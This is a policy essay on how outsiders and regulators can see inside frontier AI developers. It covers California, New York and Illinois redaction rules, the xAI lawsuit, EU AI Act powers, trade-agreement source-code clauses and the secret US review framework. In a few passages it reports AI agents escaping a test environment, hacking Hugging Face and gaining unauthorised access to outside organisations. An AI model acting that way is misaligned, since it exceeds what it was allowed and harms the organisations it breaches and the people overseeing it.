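These methods all tend to cover the service the customer buys. A hospital might learn who can access its data, how the supplier backs up its systems and how engineers approve changes. These are real organisational safety measures, but the usual security reports do not cover whether the developer finished its safety tests before launching the model, who could have stopped the launch, or how staff use more powerful models that are not for sale. A customer would have to ask about these separately.

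The non-disclosure agreement also limits how useful the answers are to anyone else. If the hospital learned that its supplier had skipped reviews, it could demand improvements or stop using the supplier, but it might not be free to warn other hospitals. Several customers could each discover part of the same problem without knowing what the others had found.

### Why these routes seldom show how a developer is run

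A person who wants an explanation of an AI decision usually has to ask the organisation that made the decision, which may not have built the system. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires the organisation using a high-risk AI system to explain certain decisions made with it. A bank could tell a loan applicant that a low income led to the refusal without knowing how the developer had tested the model.

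Many failures inside a developer, such as skipping a test for dangerous abilities before a launch, also never produce a decision that somebody could challenge. Söderlund notes that before the AI Act, EU rules on AI relied mainly on individual remedies, although many of the harms are intangible and build up slowly across society. Each person may lose too little to sue, or never realise that an AI system was involved.

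Explanations can also go out of date. *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy* (Spina Alì and Yu, 2021) reports that Google made more than 4,500 changes to its search system in 2020, or about twelve a day. An accurate explanation of one result in March might not describe how the system worked in April. In Pickett's case, a group supporting the defence pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used against him was newer than every validation study the prosecutors had cited. Only the change records could show how the software had changed since those studies.

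Pickett's lawyers came closer to seeing how a developer works than anyone else in these cases, because the bug reports and test records they won access to show how a company manages its software. But the access covered a single product, and they won it only because a murder charge rested partly on the program. The order they proposed would have let them use the material only for Pickett's defence. If their expert had found that the company routinely ignored its own test results, the expert could have told the judge under seal, but not other customers or the public.

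In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal proposes stronger whistleblower protections, partly because companies' intellectual property claims keep so much information from outsiders. An employee who saw colleagues skip a safety test would know about it without having to request records.

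## What companies may black out of published safety documents

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework describing how they manage severe risks. Each law lets developers black out trade secrets before publishing the framework, without needing an official's approval.

### What the laws require and allow

California enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and then, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, signed a negotiated rewrite in March 2026. The rewritten act copies much of SB 53 almost word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety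 Measures Act*, which went further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The framework requirement applies to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These laws would not cover a capable model trained with less computation.

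A framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, how it reviews its safeguards before a launch, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it makes sure staff follow the framework. Most of these are organisational safety measures. The monitoring software in the earlier example is a safeguard against misuse, so the company would probably have to describe it in general terms. A careful company would also mention the rule that a second person reviews every change. New York requires companies to describe the ten subjects "in detail", but the other two laws don't include that phrase.

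Companies must also publish a report with each new model above the threshold. The largest developers' reports must summarise how they assessed the model's catastrophic risks and what they found. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The redaction clauses are nearly identical and cover both kinds of document. A developer may remove whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

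| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| How long the company must keep the full text | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Outsiders with a right to see the full text | None | None so far | The annual auditor |
| Who can sue over a redaction | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

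An attorney general who suspected a violation could presumably use a subpoena or lawsuit to seek the full text that companies must keep. New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks, but the law does not specify whether the office could insist on unredacted copies. In Illinois, officials receive even the auditor's report in redacted form (DLA Piper, 2026).

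Suppose the company's draft framework reads: "The monitor alerts staff when a conversation scores above 0.8. A second engineer reviews every change to the monitor, except during outages." The company could black out the number on cybersecurity grounds and explain that it had removed an alarm threshold. It would find it much harder to justify removing "except during outages", because rivals would gain little from learning about the exception, and without it readers would think that the review rule had no gaps. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Blacking out the exception might therefore violate both this prohibition and the limits on redaction.

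The New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an earlier text of the act, also allowed companies to redact information to protect the privacy of employees and customers. The final version does not list privacy as a separate reason for redaction, so a company that wanted to hide the name of the person who can stop a launch would have to cite public safety or a privacy law.

A reader who suspects that a redaction is unjustified cannot demand a ruling on it. Only the state's attorney general can sue, probably by arguing that the company failed to publish a compliant document. The attorney general would have to decide whether to investigate before seeing the redacted text, and might then have to show that the redaction was unnecessary. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and the largest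 developers take in many times more.

Employees can make enforcement easier. California and Illinois protect staff who handle the risk of serious safety incidents and who report their employer to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. A company cannot use a non-disclosure agreement to prevent such reports. An employee who helped write the framework could report that a supposed trade secret was an embarrassing exception to the review rule. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section.

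### Which criticisms of the bills still apply

Hattingh examined bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan two weeks before California's SB 53 became law. He accepted that AI companies have valuable secrets that deserve protection, but objected that the bills would let them remove facts the public needs to judge a danger. In his example, a developer invents an efficient safety test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone. The developer could black out the entire procedure and still comply, so readers would know that a test existed but not whether it was any good.

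He also warned that companies would get away with weak trade secret claims, because the bills contained no procedure for testing them. The bills gave some protection by requiring companies to justify redactions, but they did not define an adequate justification, so "withheld to protect trade secrets" might be enough.

Both criticisms apply to the enacted laws. All three let companies redact trade secrets even when they are critical to safety, and only the attorney general can contest a redaction, by suing. The word "necessary" does limit redactions, because a company that can protect its secret by removing one number doesn't need to remove the whole paragraph. But unless the attorney general sues, the company itself decides what is necessary.

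According to Hattingh, every bill except California's allowed the attorney general to request the unredacted framework, and New York's gave its homeland security division the same right. He thought even this was inadequate, because nothing required officials to request the document or explained what they could do with it. The final New York and Illinois laws omit this right. Officials could have used it to check redactions without revealing anything to a rival, so trade secrecy is a poor reason for leaving it out.

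Hattingh considered annual audits, which Illinois has adopted, the most promising safeguard in the bills. Auditors there may see the unredacted version of everything a developer publishes under the law. They must check compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including its redaction clause, so they should examine whether each redaction was necessary. Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer, with many other things to check, would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed trade secret claim.

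The Illinois law partly addresses this. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. However, the developer still selects and pays the auditor. The law also requires the auditor to have access to experts in AI safety, but not to experts in trade secret law. That might not matter much in easy cases, since an auditor would need no legal training to notice that a company had blacked out the words "except during outages". It is much harder to judge whether a new testing method has independent economic value, and auditors may well defer to the company on that question.

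### A public-interest exception and a way to challenge redactions

Hattingh proposes two changes. The more important, in his view, is a public-interest exception, under which a company could not redact information as a trade secret if disclosing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The company could still redact the information on other grounds, such as public safety. The second would let a legislature exempt some details from disclosure completely, such as model weights, and require companies to disclose others, such as enough about a safety test to judge whether it is adequate.

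Some laws already limit trade secret protection for safety information. California's Public Resources Code denies this protection to certain health and safety data. Pennsylvania's rules on oil and other storage tanks can require companies to disclose information about public health, safety or the environment even if it is a trade secret. A proposed federal law on AI liability would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published certain information, and would let them redact a trade secret only if it was unrelated to the product's safety.

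Hattingh's other proposal is a procedure for challenging redactions:

1. The developer sends the attorney general its redactions and the reasons for them.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can respond and suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the corrected framework.

The state could make these reviews optional or compulsory, decide who has to prove what, or assign the reviews to an independent body. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let officials challenge secrecy claims. The chemical rules also let members of the public petition for a challenge.

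Developers' most forceful objections to forced disclosure have come in court, though they concerned a different California law. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, Elon Musk's company xAI called that law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime that hands competitors a roadmap" for building its models. A developer could make the same objection to Hattingh's exception, which would apply to secrets that are both valuable and important to safety. A company forced to publish a new safety test could never make it secret again, even if a court later decided that the public had not needed to see it.

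A company could also complain that nobody knows in advance how much detail "reasonably" informs the public. A cautious company might publish more than the law requires, while others might withhold details until the attorney general sues.

Hattingh replies that the exception would burden developers only lightly. Unless somebody challenged a redaction, the exception would apply only if the developer itself concluded that the public needed the information, that there was no other way to inform the public, and that no other ground for redaction applied. Developers could also still choose what to put in a framework and how to word it.

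That freedom reassures developers but also makes the exception easy to avoid. A company that feared having to publish its new test could describe it in one vague sentence, leaving nothing to redact. The exception would work better with a rule about how much detail a framework must contain.

The challenge procedure is easier to defend because the secret would go only to officials. It would expose weak claims, such as an attempt to hide an exception to a review rule, without giving rivals anything of value. Its main drawbacks are that the attorney general would need staff who could judge technical claims and would have to store the documents securely. The public-interest exception is easiest to justify when the public needs the information to act, for example when a hospital has to decide whether to stop using a model. But an expert overseer could usually judge in confidence whether a secret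 test works.

### When forced disclosure takes a company's property

The American Constitution limits a state's power to make companies publish trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as a form of property. Forced publication destroys a secret's value, so it can count as a taking. The outcome often depends on whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation", meaning it invested in the information with good reason to believe the government would not disclose it.

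The leading case is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data about its pesticides so that it could sell them. Congress later changed the law to let the agency publish some of the data. For a period before the change, the law had guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, and the Court held that publishing data submitted during that period could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after the change, because it knew by then that the agency might publish them.

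The Court left the law in place and told Monsanto to seek compensation for any taking, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of the law. Having to pay compensation could still strongly deter a state from requiring disclosure. If a developer persuaded a court that a published training method was worth $100 million, taxpayers might have to pay for it.

In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), a federal appeals court went further in protecting companies. Massachusetts had passed a law that let it publish tobacco ingredients if that could reduce public health risks. The court ruled against the state, although nobody had explicitly promised the companies secrecy. Hattingh explains that the court inferred they could reasonably expect it because American law had a long tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

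This is why Hattingh wants states to adopt a public-interest exception early. If states let AI companies redact every trade secret for ten years, the companies could argue, as Philip Morris did, that they had come to rely on that protection. Suppose a developer invents a safety test in 2026 and blacks it out under SB 53, and in 2030 California begins requiring companies to publish such tests. The developer could reasonably argue that it had invested in the test under the old rule, but its argument would be much weaker for a test it invented in 2031.

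SB 53 differs, however, from the promise that Monsanto received. Monsanto handed over its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, while an AI developer keeps its unredacted framework. SB 53 also allows redactions without guaranteeing that California always will. A court that followed Monsanto closely might therefore reject the developer's claim, while one that followed the tobacco decision might accept it. The law could reduce this uncertainty by expressly warning that the state might later require disclosure.

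A state can also offer companies something in return for disclosure, such as protection from some lawsuits. Hattingh thinks permission to operate in a particular market might also count. The constitutional problem is much smaller when a company has to show its secrets only to officials who must keep them confidential, because rivals learn nothing and the information keeps most of its value.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

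A federal appeals court is now considering how these principles apply to AI. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued three days before the first deadline, January 1, 2026.

xAI argues that the law takes its property, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is unconstitutionally vague. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the company makes two takings arguments. One is that the law interferes with its reasonable expectation of secrecy. The other is that forced publication is a taking in itself, much as if the state had seized a building. If courts accepted the second argument, a company's expectations would matter far less, and Hattingh's plan to shape them early would give states little protection.

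In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found xAI's description of its datasets too general to show that they were trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. This was a serious weakness because xAI had stated in its motion that it was challenging the law under the Takings Clause only as applied to itself, so it needed facts about its own data. It could have asked to give them to the judge under seal.

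The judge left the takings argument open, writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The company could still win with better evidence.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California asked the court to uphold the decision because the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The judges heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

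How much the law threatens xAI depends on how much detail a summary needs, which LawAI notes AB 2013 does not specify. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A summary might tell her where a dataset came from and when the company collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A rival could hardly rebuild Grok from such a summary. LawAI also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries, which makes xAI's warning about a roadmap less convincing, although xAI may have secrets that the other two do not.

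If xAI wins, adopting a public-interest exception like Hattingh's will be riskier for states. The current redaction rules would probably survive, because they let companies withhold the information that the Takings Clause protects. A win for California in this appeal would settle less, because the court is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily and could rule against xAI simply for offering too few facts.

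### California's first year

Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to produce any frameworks. It lets a company describe its approach in general terms, so the company can leave a sensitive detail out of its first draft and have nothing to redact. It then does not have to tell readers that anything is missing, justify the omission or keep a fuller version for five years. The number of redactions in a framework is therefore a poor measure of secrecy.

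Suppose one developer publishes a 40-page framework with three redactions and explains each of them, while another publishes eight pages of general principles with no redactions. Readers learn more from the first, even though it has more redactions. To find out what either company had left out, somebody would have to compare its framework with its internal procedures, and SB 53 gives no outsider a right to do that.

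In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a report on how California should carry out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies verify their claims. The report says that several early decisions will shape California's approach for years, including how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be. That decision may affect the public more than any change to the redaction clause, since a company can avoid the need for redactions by writing vaguely.

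Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They think the need has grown since the law passed, because AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Their report draws on people who know the subject well, some of whom have since taken jobs with interested parties: one of its writers now works for the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, another works for Anthropic, and one of its advisers works for OpenAI.

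California has so far relied much more on trusting companies' redactions than on verifying them. The state can punish a company for an unjustified redaction, but no official routinely sees the redacted text. New York's law may offer a useful comparison from January 2027, when many of the same developers will have to describe their practices "in detail". If their frameworks hardly change, either the frameworks were already detailed enough or New York is not enforcing that requirement.

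## What regulators can see in confidence

Unlike California officials, European Union officials can demand the full text of a safety framework, and much more, from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The US federal government now reviews some of the most capable models before release, but it refuses to publish the rules for these reviews.

Confidential disclosure can fail because the regulator lacks the legal power to get the information or because a company stalls. It can also fail when the regulator gets everything it asks for, if nobody outside can check what the regulator did with it. Suppose the company with the monitoring software hands over its complete review log, which shows that engineers skipped one review in twenty. The regulator might order the company to fix the problem, decide that it doesn't matter, or never open the file, and the hospital would have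 no way to tell which.

### What European regulators can demand

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for high-risk systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

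| Article | Who can use it | What they can get | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | AI Office and national authorities | Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | They must ask for it |
| 91 | Commission | That documentation and any additional information | It must be necessary to assess compliance |
| 92 | AI Office | Access to the model, including source code | Existing information is insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
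| 74 | National authorities | Documents and data for a high-risk system, and sometimes its source code | For source code, other checks must have fallen short |

The technical documentation covers much of what companies keep from the public. It includes the model's architecture and size, the main design choices, the training methods, the data and the computing power used. Most developers don't publish their training compute, but the AI Office can ask any of them for it. Developers must also document their safety tests if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

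If the documents leave doubts, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can then require a company to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million for refusing to answer or giving a misleading answer, while California's maximum fine is $1 million.

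Article 74 of the EU AI Act lets national authorities see source code only as a last resort. An authority must give reasons for its request and show that it needs the code to judge whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the company's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The power has little use yet, because amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 postponed the requirements for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

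Everyone who applies the Act, including outside experts, has a duty of confidentiality under Article 78. They must protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. The deletion rule reduces the risk of leaks, but it may also make it harder to check later whether the authority read the evidence properly.

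### Safety routines and code authorship

None of these articles mentions code authorship. A company must document how it trained a model, but not which engineer, AI model or supplier wrote the training software. The Commission could still ask about authorship under Article 91 if it tied the question to one of the company's duties. For example, developers of models with systemic risk must keep them secure. If AI writes most changes to the software that protects the weights, the Commission could reasonably ask how many of those changes a human read. It would be harder to justify asking what share of all the company's code is written by AI.

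The Act covers organisational safety measures much better, mainly through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document finished in July 2025 that companies can follow to demonstrate compliance. Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must describe the assignment in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

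In the monitoring example, the head of engineering might own the risk that the software misses an attack, while a board committee oversees how that executive handles it. A risk team would support and monitor the work. An internal auditor would provide assurance by checking, among other things, whether engineers followed the code-review rule. A regulator that received this description would know whom to question about the skipped reviews.

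Signatories to the Code must give the AI Office their frameworks unredacted, unless national security laws require redactions. They have to publish at most a summary, and they can remove commercially sensitive information from it. The Code separates public from confidential disclosure more clearly than California's law does.

A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show that it complies in some other way. The bigger gap is for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that the Code requires a detailed report on a model when the company puts it on the market. Before then, the main document is the general safety framework. When a model's capabilities change materially, the company must reassess it, but the company decides which changes are material.

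An internal model also gives outsiders few signs that it exists. No customers complain about it and no researchers test it, so regulators may not know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because oversight requires information that regulators can get only through oversight. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. The Code requires companies to report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, but companies can report only the incidents they notice.

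### The first European requests

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. Mätzler writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers, who might tell it about internal models it would otherwise not know to ask about.

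*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. One set concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and the other concerned copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or published no summary of their training data.

Two incidents from the summer made the safety questions urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman's warning in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

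Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. None of the coverage mentions a demand for source code or direct access to a model.

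Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The OpenAI models were still in internal testing, and many of the Act's duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market. If the companies successfully argued that the Act did not cover the incidents, the Commission could have broad powers but be unable to use them for the models that had caused the most alarm.

The public knows the topics of the requests, but not the questions or answers. Some secrecy is normal during an investigation. But unless the Commission eventually publishes its conclusions, outsiders won't be able to judge whether it asked OpenAI and Anthropic the right questions.

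### Whether the Act's secrecy rules go too far

Gauci criticises the Act for blurring public and confidential disclosure, and traces the problem to Article 78. Officials may request only what is strictly necessary, but the Act doesn't define that standard. It also has no procedure for settling disputes over secrecy or for showing officials sensitive material under controlled conditions.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act limits what officials may ask for and what they may do with it, but it gives companies no right to refuse a justified request. A developer that withheld its review log from the Commission only because the log was a trade secret would risk a fine. It could still argue that the log wasn't strictly necessary, and the model might no longer be on sale by the time that dispute was settled.

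Gauci's proposed remedies would shorten disputes over secrecy claims. A company would have 30 days to justify a claim, and if it failed, the authority would see the material in a secure environment. Authorities would also have panels of experts bound to secrecy and secure facilities for examining algorithms.

These remedies would help regulators, but the public would still have to trust the regulators. Some scholars therefore want public-interest exceptions to trade secret law, like the one Hattingh proposed for American safety frameworks. Keller and Aplin (2026) oppose this approach in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency* because they expect such exceptions to be uncertain and too broad, and to work badly. For instance, an exception broad enough to expose the skipped reviews might also expose the monitor's alarm threshold.

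They prefer what they call third-party participation and public-interest stewardship. In the monitoring case, a patients' organisation might put questions to the regulator, while a body acting for the public read the confidential answers and reported whether they were satisfactory. That would make it harder for the regulator to ignore the log. How well this worked would depend largely on who chose the stewards and whether they could speak publicly if the regulator did nothing.

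### Trade agreements that protect source code

A government can also give up some of its power to inspect software by signing a trade agreement. Many recent agreements bar the parties from demanding the source code of foreign software as a condition for importing, selling or using that software. Software companies sought these clauses because they feared that governments, especially China's, would demand their code and pass it to local competitors.

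The Trans-Pacific trade pact known as the CPTPP, in force since 2018, contains an early limit on governments' power to demand source code. The limit covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, but it has no specific exception for a regulator investigating a product. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) protects both source code and the algorithms expressed in it, but lets a regulator or court demand either one for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks.

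The 2021 trade agreement between the EU and Britain has narrower exceptions, which cover courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect users' safety online, among others. If the AI Office demanded a British developer's code to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might object that the danger was unrelated to users' safety online. The EU could rely on the agreement's general exceptions for matters such as public security, but it would have to show that the demand was justified.

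Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen, argue that even the USMCA's exception is too narrow for AI audits. An investigation of one developer after an accident clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a "specific" inspection includes an annual audit of every developer, or a requirement that all of them submit code before launching a model. A law that made companies show their code to a private auditor before selling a product might also fall outside the exception, because a private auditor is not a regulatory body.

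Defenders of the clauses reply that "inspection" and "examination" are broad words, and that a government does not need to collect everyone's code when it can ask for the code it needs. The AI Act roughly follows this approach, since regulators request source code for a stated reason after other information has proved insufficient.

The clauses probably obstruct AI audits less than the critics fear, because model weights, training data and test results are not source code in the ordinary sense. These matter more than source code for most questions about a model's abilities. The clauses are more of an obstacle to auditing conventional software such as the monitor. A developer usually cannot sue under the clauses and would have to persuade its own government to bring a case. But a government writing a new law may leave audits out to avoid a dispute.

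Support for source-code clauses has weakened. In October 2023 the United States stopped backing one in World Trade Organization talks on digital trade, to give Congress more room to regulate technology companies. The text the negotiators published in July 2024 does not include one, but the older agreements remain in force.

### The unpublished American framework

The U.S. federal government has obtained early access to models without a law requiring it. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to write, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain the text, describes the plan. A developer would ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer would give the government up to 30 days of access before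 anyone else, and selected "trusted partners" would also get early access.

The White House stressed that the arrangement was voluntary and that the White House was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led it to suspend two models worldwide. The department relied on export-control powers that no administration had used on an AI model before. It lifted the controls on June 30. After that, a developer might not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

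Officials finished the framework by the August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The framework is supposed to set the rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property while the government has access to a model, so it probably contains the terms on which officials promise to keep a developer's secrets. Publishing those terms would let other developers and state regulators learn from them, and would not reveal any of the secrets.

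Little else is known about the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites reports that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Test results may also stay private. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that the national cyber director told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models.

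Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government tests models well or treats their developers equally. Allen (2026) warns in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration could use its choice of models to reward friendly companies and punish others. There is no public evidence that reviewers have done this, but even a fair reviewer cannot prove it is fair while the criteria are secret. Protect Democracy adds that researchers working to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face don't know whether the government tests for that kind of failure.

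On September 9, twenty-eight organisations, including conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity and progressive ones such as the Center for American Progress, asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some passages for confidentiality or national security, but does not accept withholding the standards, requirements and structure. It also argues that rules known only to the largest developers could entrench those companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations.

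Keeping parts of the system secret has benefits. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and spies could use a list of trusted partners to decide which companies to break into for an unreleased model. Protect Democracy wants to know who the partners are and how the government chooses them, but says it is not asking for the classified tests or thresholds. The selection criteria seem safe to publish, but it is less clear whether the names are.

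### Why the government refused to release it

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even when one does, the agency must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the protected part. Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records on August 7 and sued on September 1. Two weeks later it had 132 pages from the White House science office. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they contained almost nothing except grey boxes and the names of two officials.

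Protect Democracy then narrowed its request under an agreement with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined to produce the key documents on October 30. The government withheld all 30 records it had found and claimed that it could not separate out a single passage for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of the records.

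| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information. It is a surprising reason to withhold the framework, because the executive order does not designate the framework as classified. When reporters asked about the text in August, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the document later, which classification rules sometimes allow even after a request arrives. The judge can ask to read the seven pages in private, so confidential disclosure may be used to check whether the government's own secrecy is justified.

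Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The government relies on a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyber threats and defences. That law may protect what a company told officials about a weakness in its systems, but it is harder to see how it protects a whole set of rules that officials wrote themselves.

Exemption 5 covers legal advice, internal deliberations and communications with the president. It fits the draft order well, but the framework is a finished document that officials have shown to companies. Courts generally don't let agencies use its protection for deliberations to hide the rules they apply. The protection for presidential communications is broader and can extend to final documents, so it may be the government's better argument. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by early November.

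The government did not cite Exemption 4, which protects companies' trade secrets, as a reason for withholding the framework itself from the public.

### How Exemption 4 came to protect more than trade secrets

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the government obtains from someone else. The federal appeals court in Washington defines trade secrets narrowly here, as valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices used to make goods for sale. Companies therefore rely mostly on the protection for confidential commercial information.

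For 45 years, courts usually treated information as confidential only if releasing it would probably either make it harder for the government to get such information in the future or substantially harm the company's competitive position. The competitive harm condition was a real obstacle to secrecy because the agency had to explain how a rival would benefit.

The Supreme Court abandoned that test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating shop took in food stamps. A trial judge found that releasing the figures might increase competition among grocers but would not cause them substantial harm, and ordered their release. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it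 private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is always necessary.

Suppose the company in the monitoring example gives a federal agency its review log under a promise of secrecy, and a journalist requests the log. Before 2019, the agency would have had to argue that rivals could use the record of skipped reviews to do the company substantial harm. Now it may be enough that the company never shows such logs to outsiders. The log might stay secret as confidential business information even if no court would call it a trade secret. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented on this point, feared agencies would withhold information for reasons no better than "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia".

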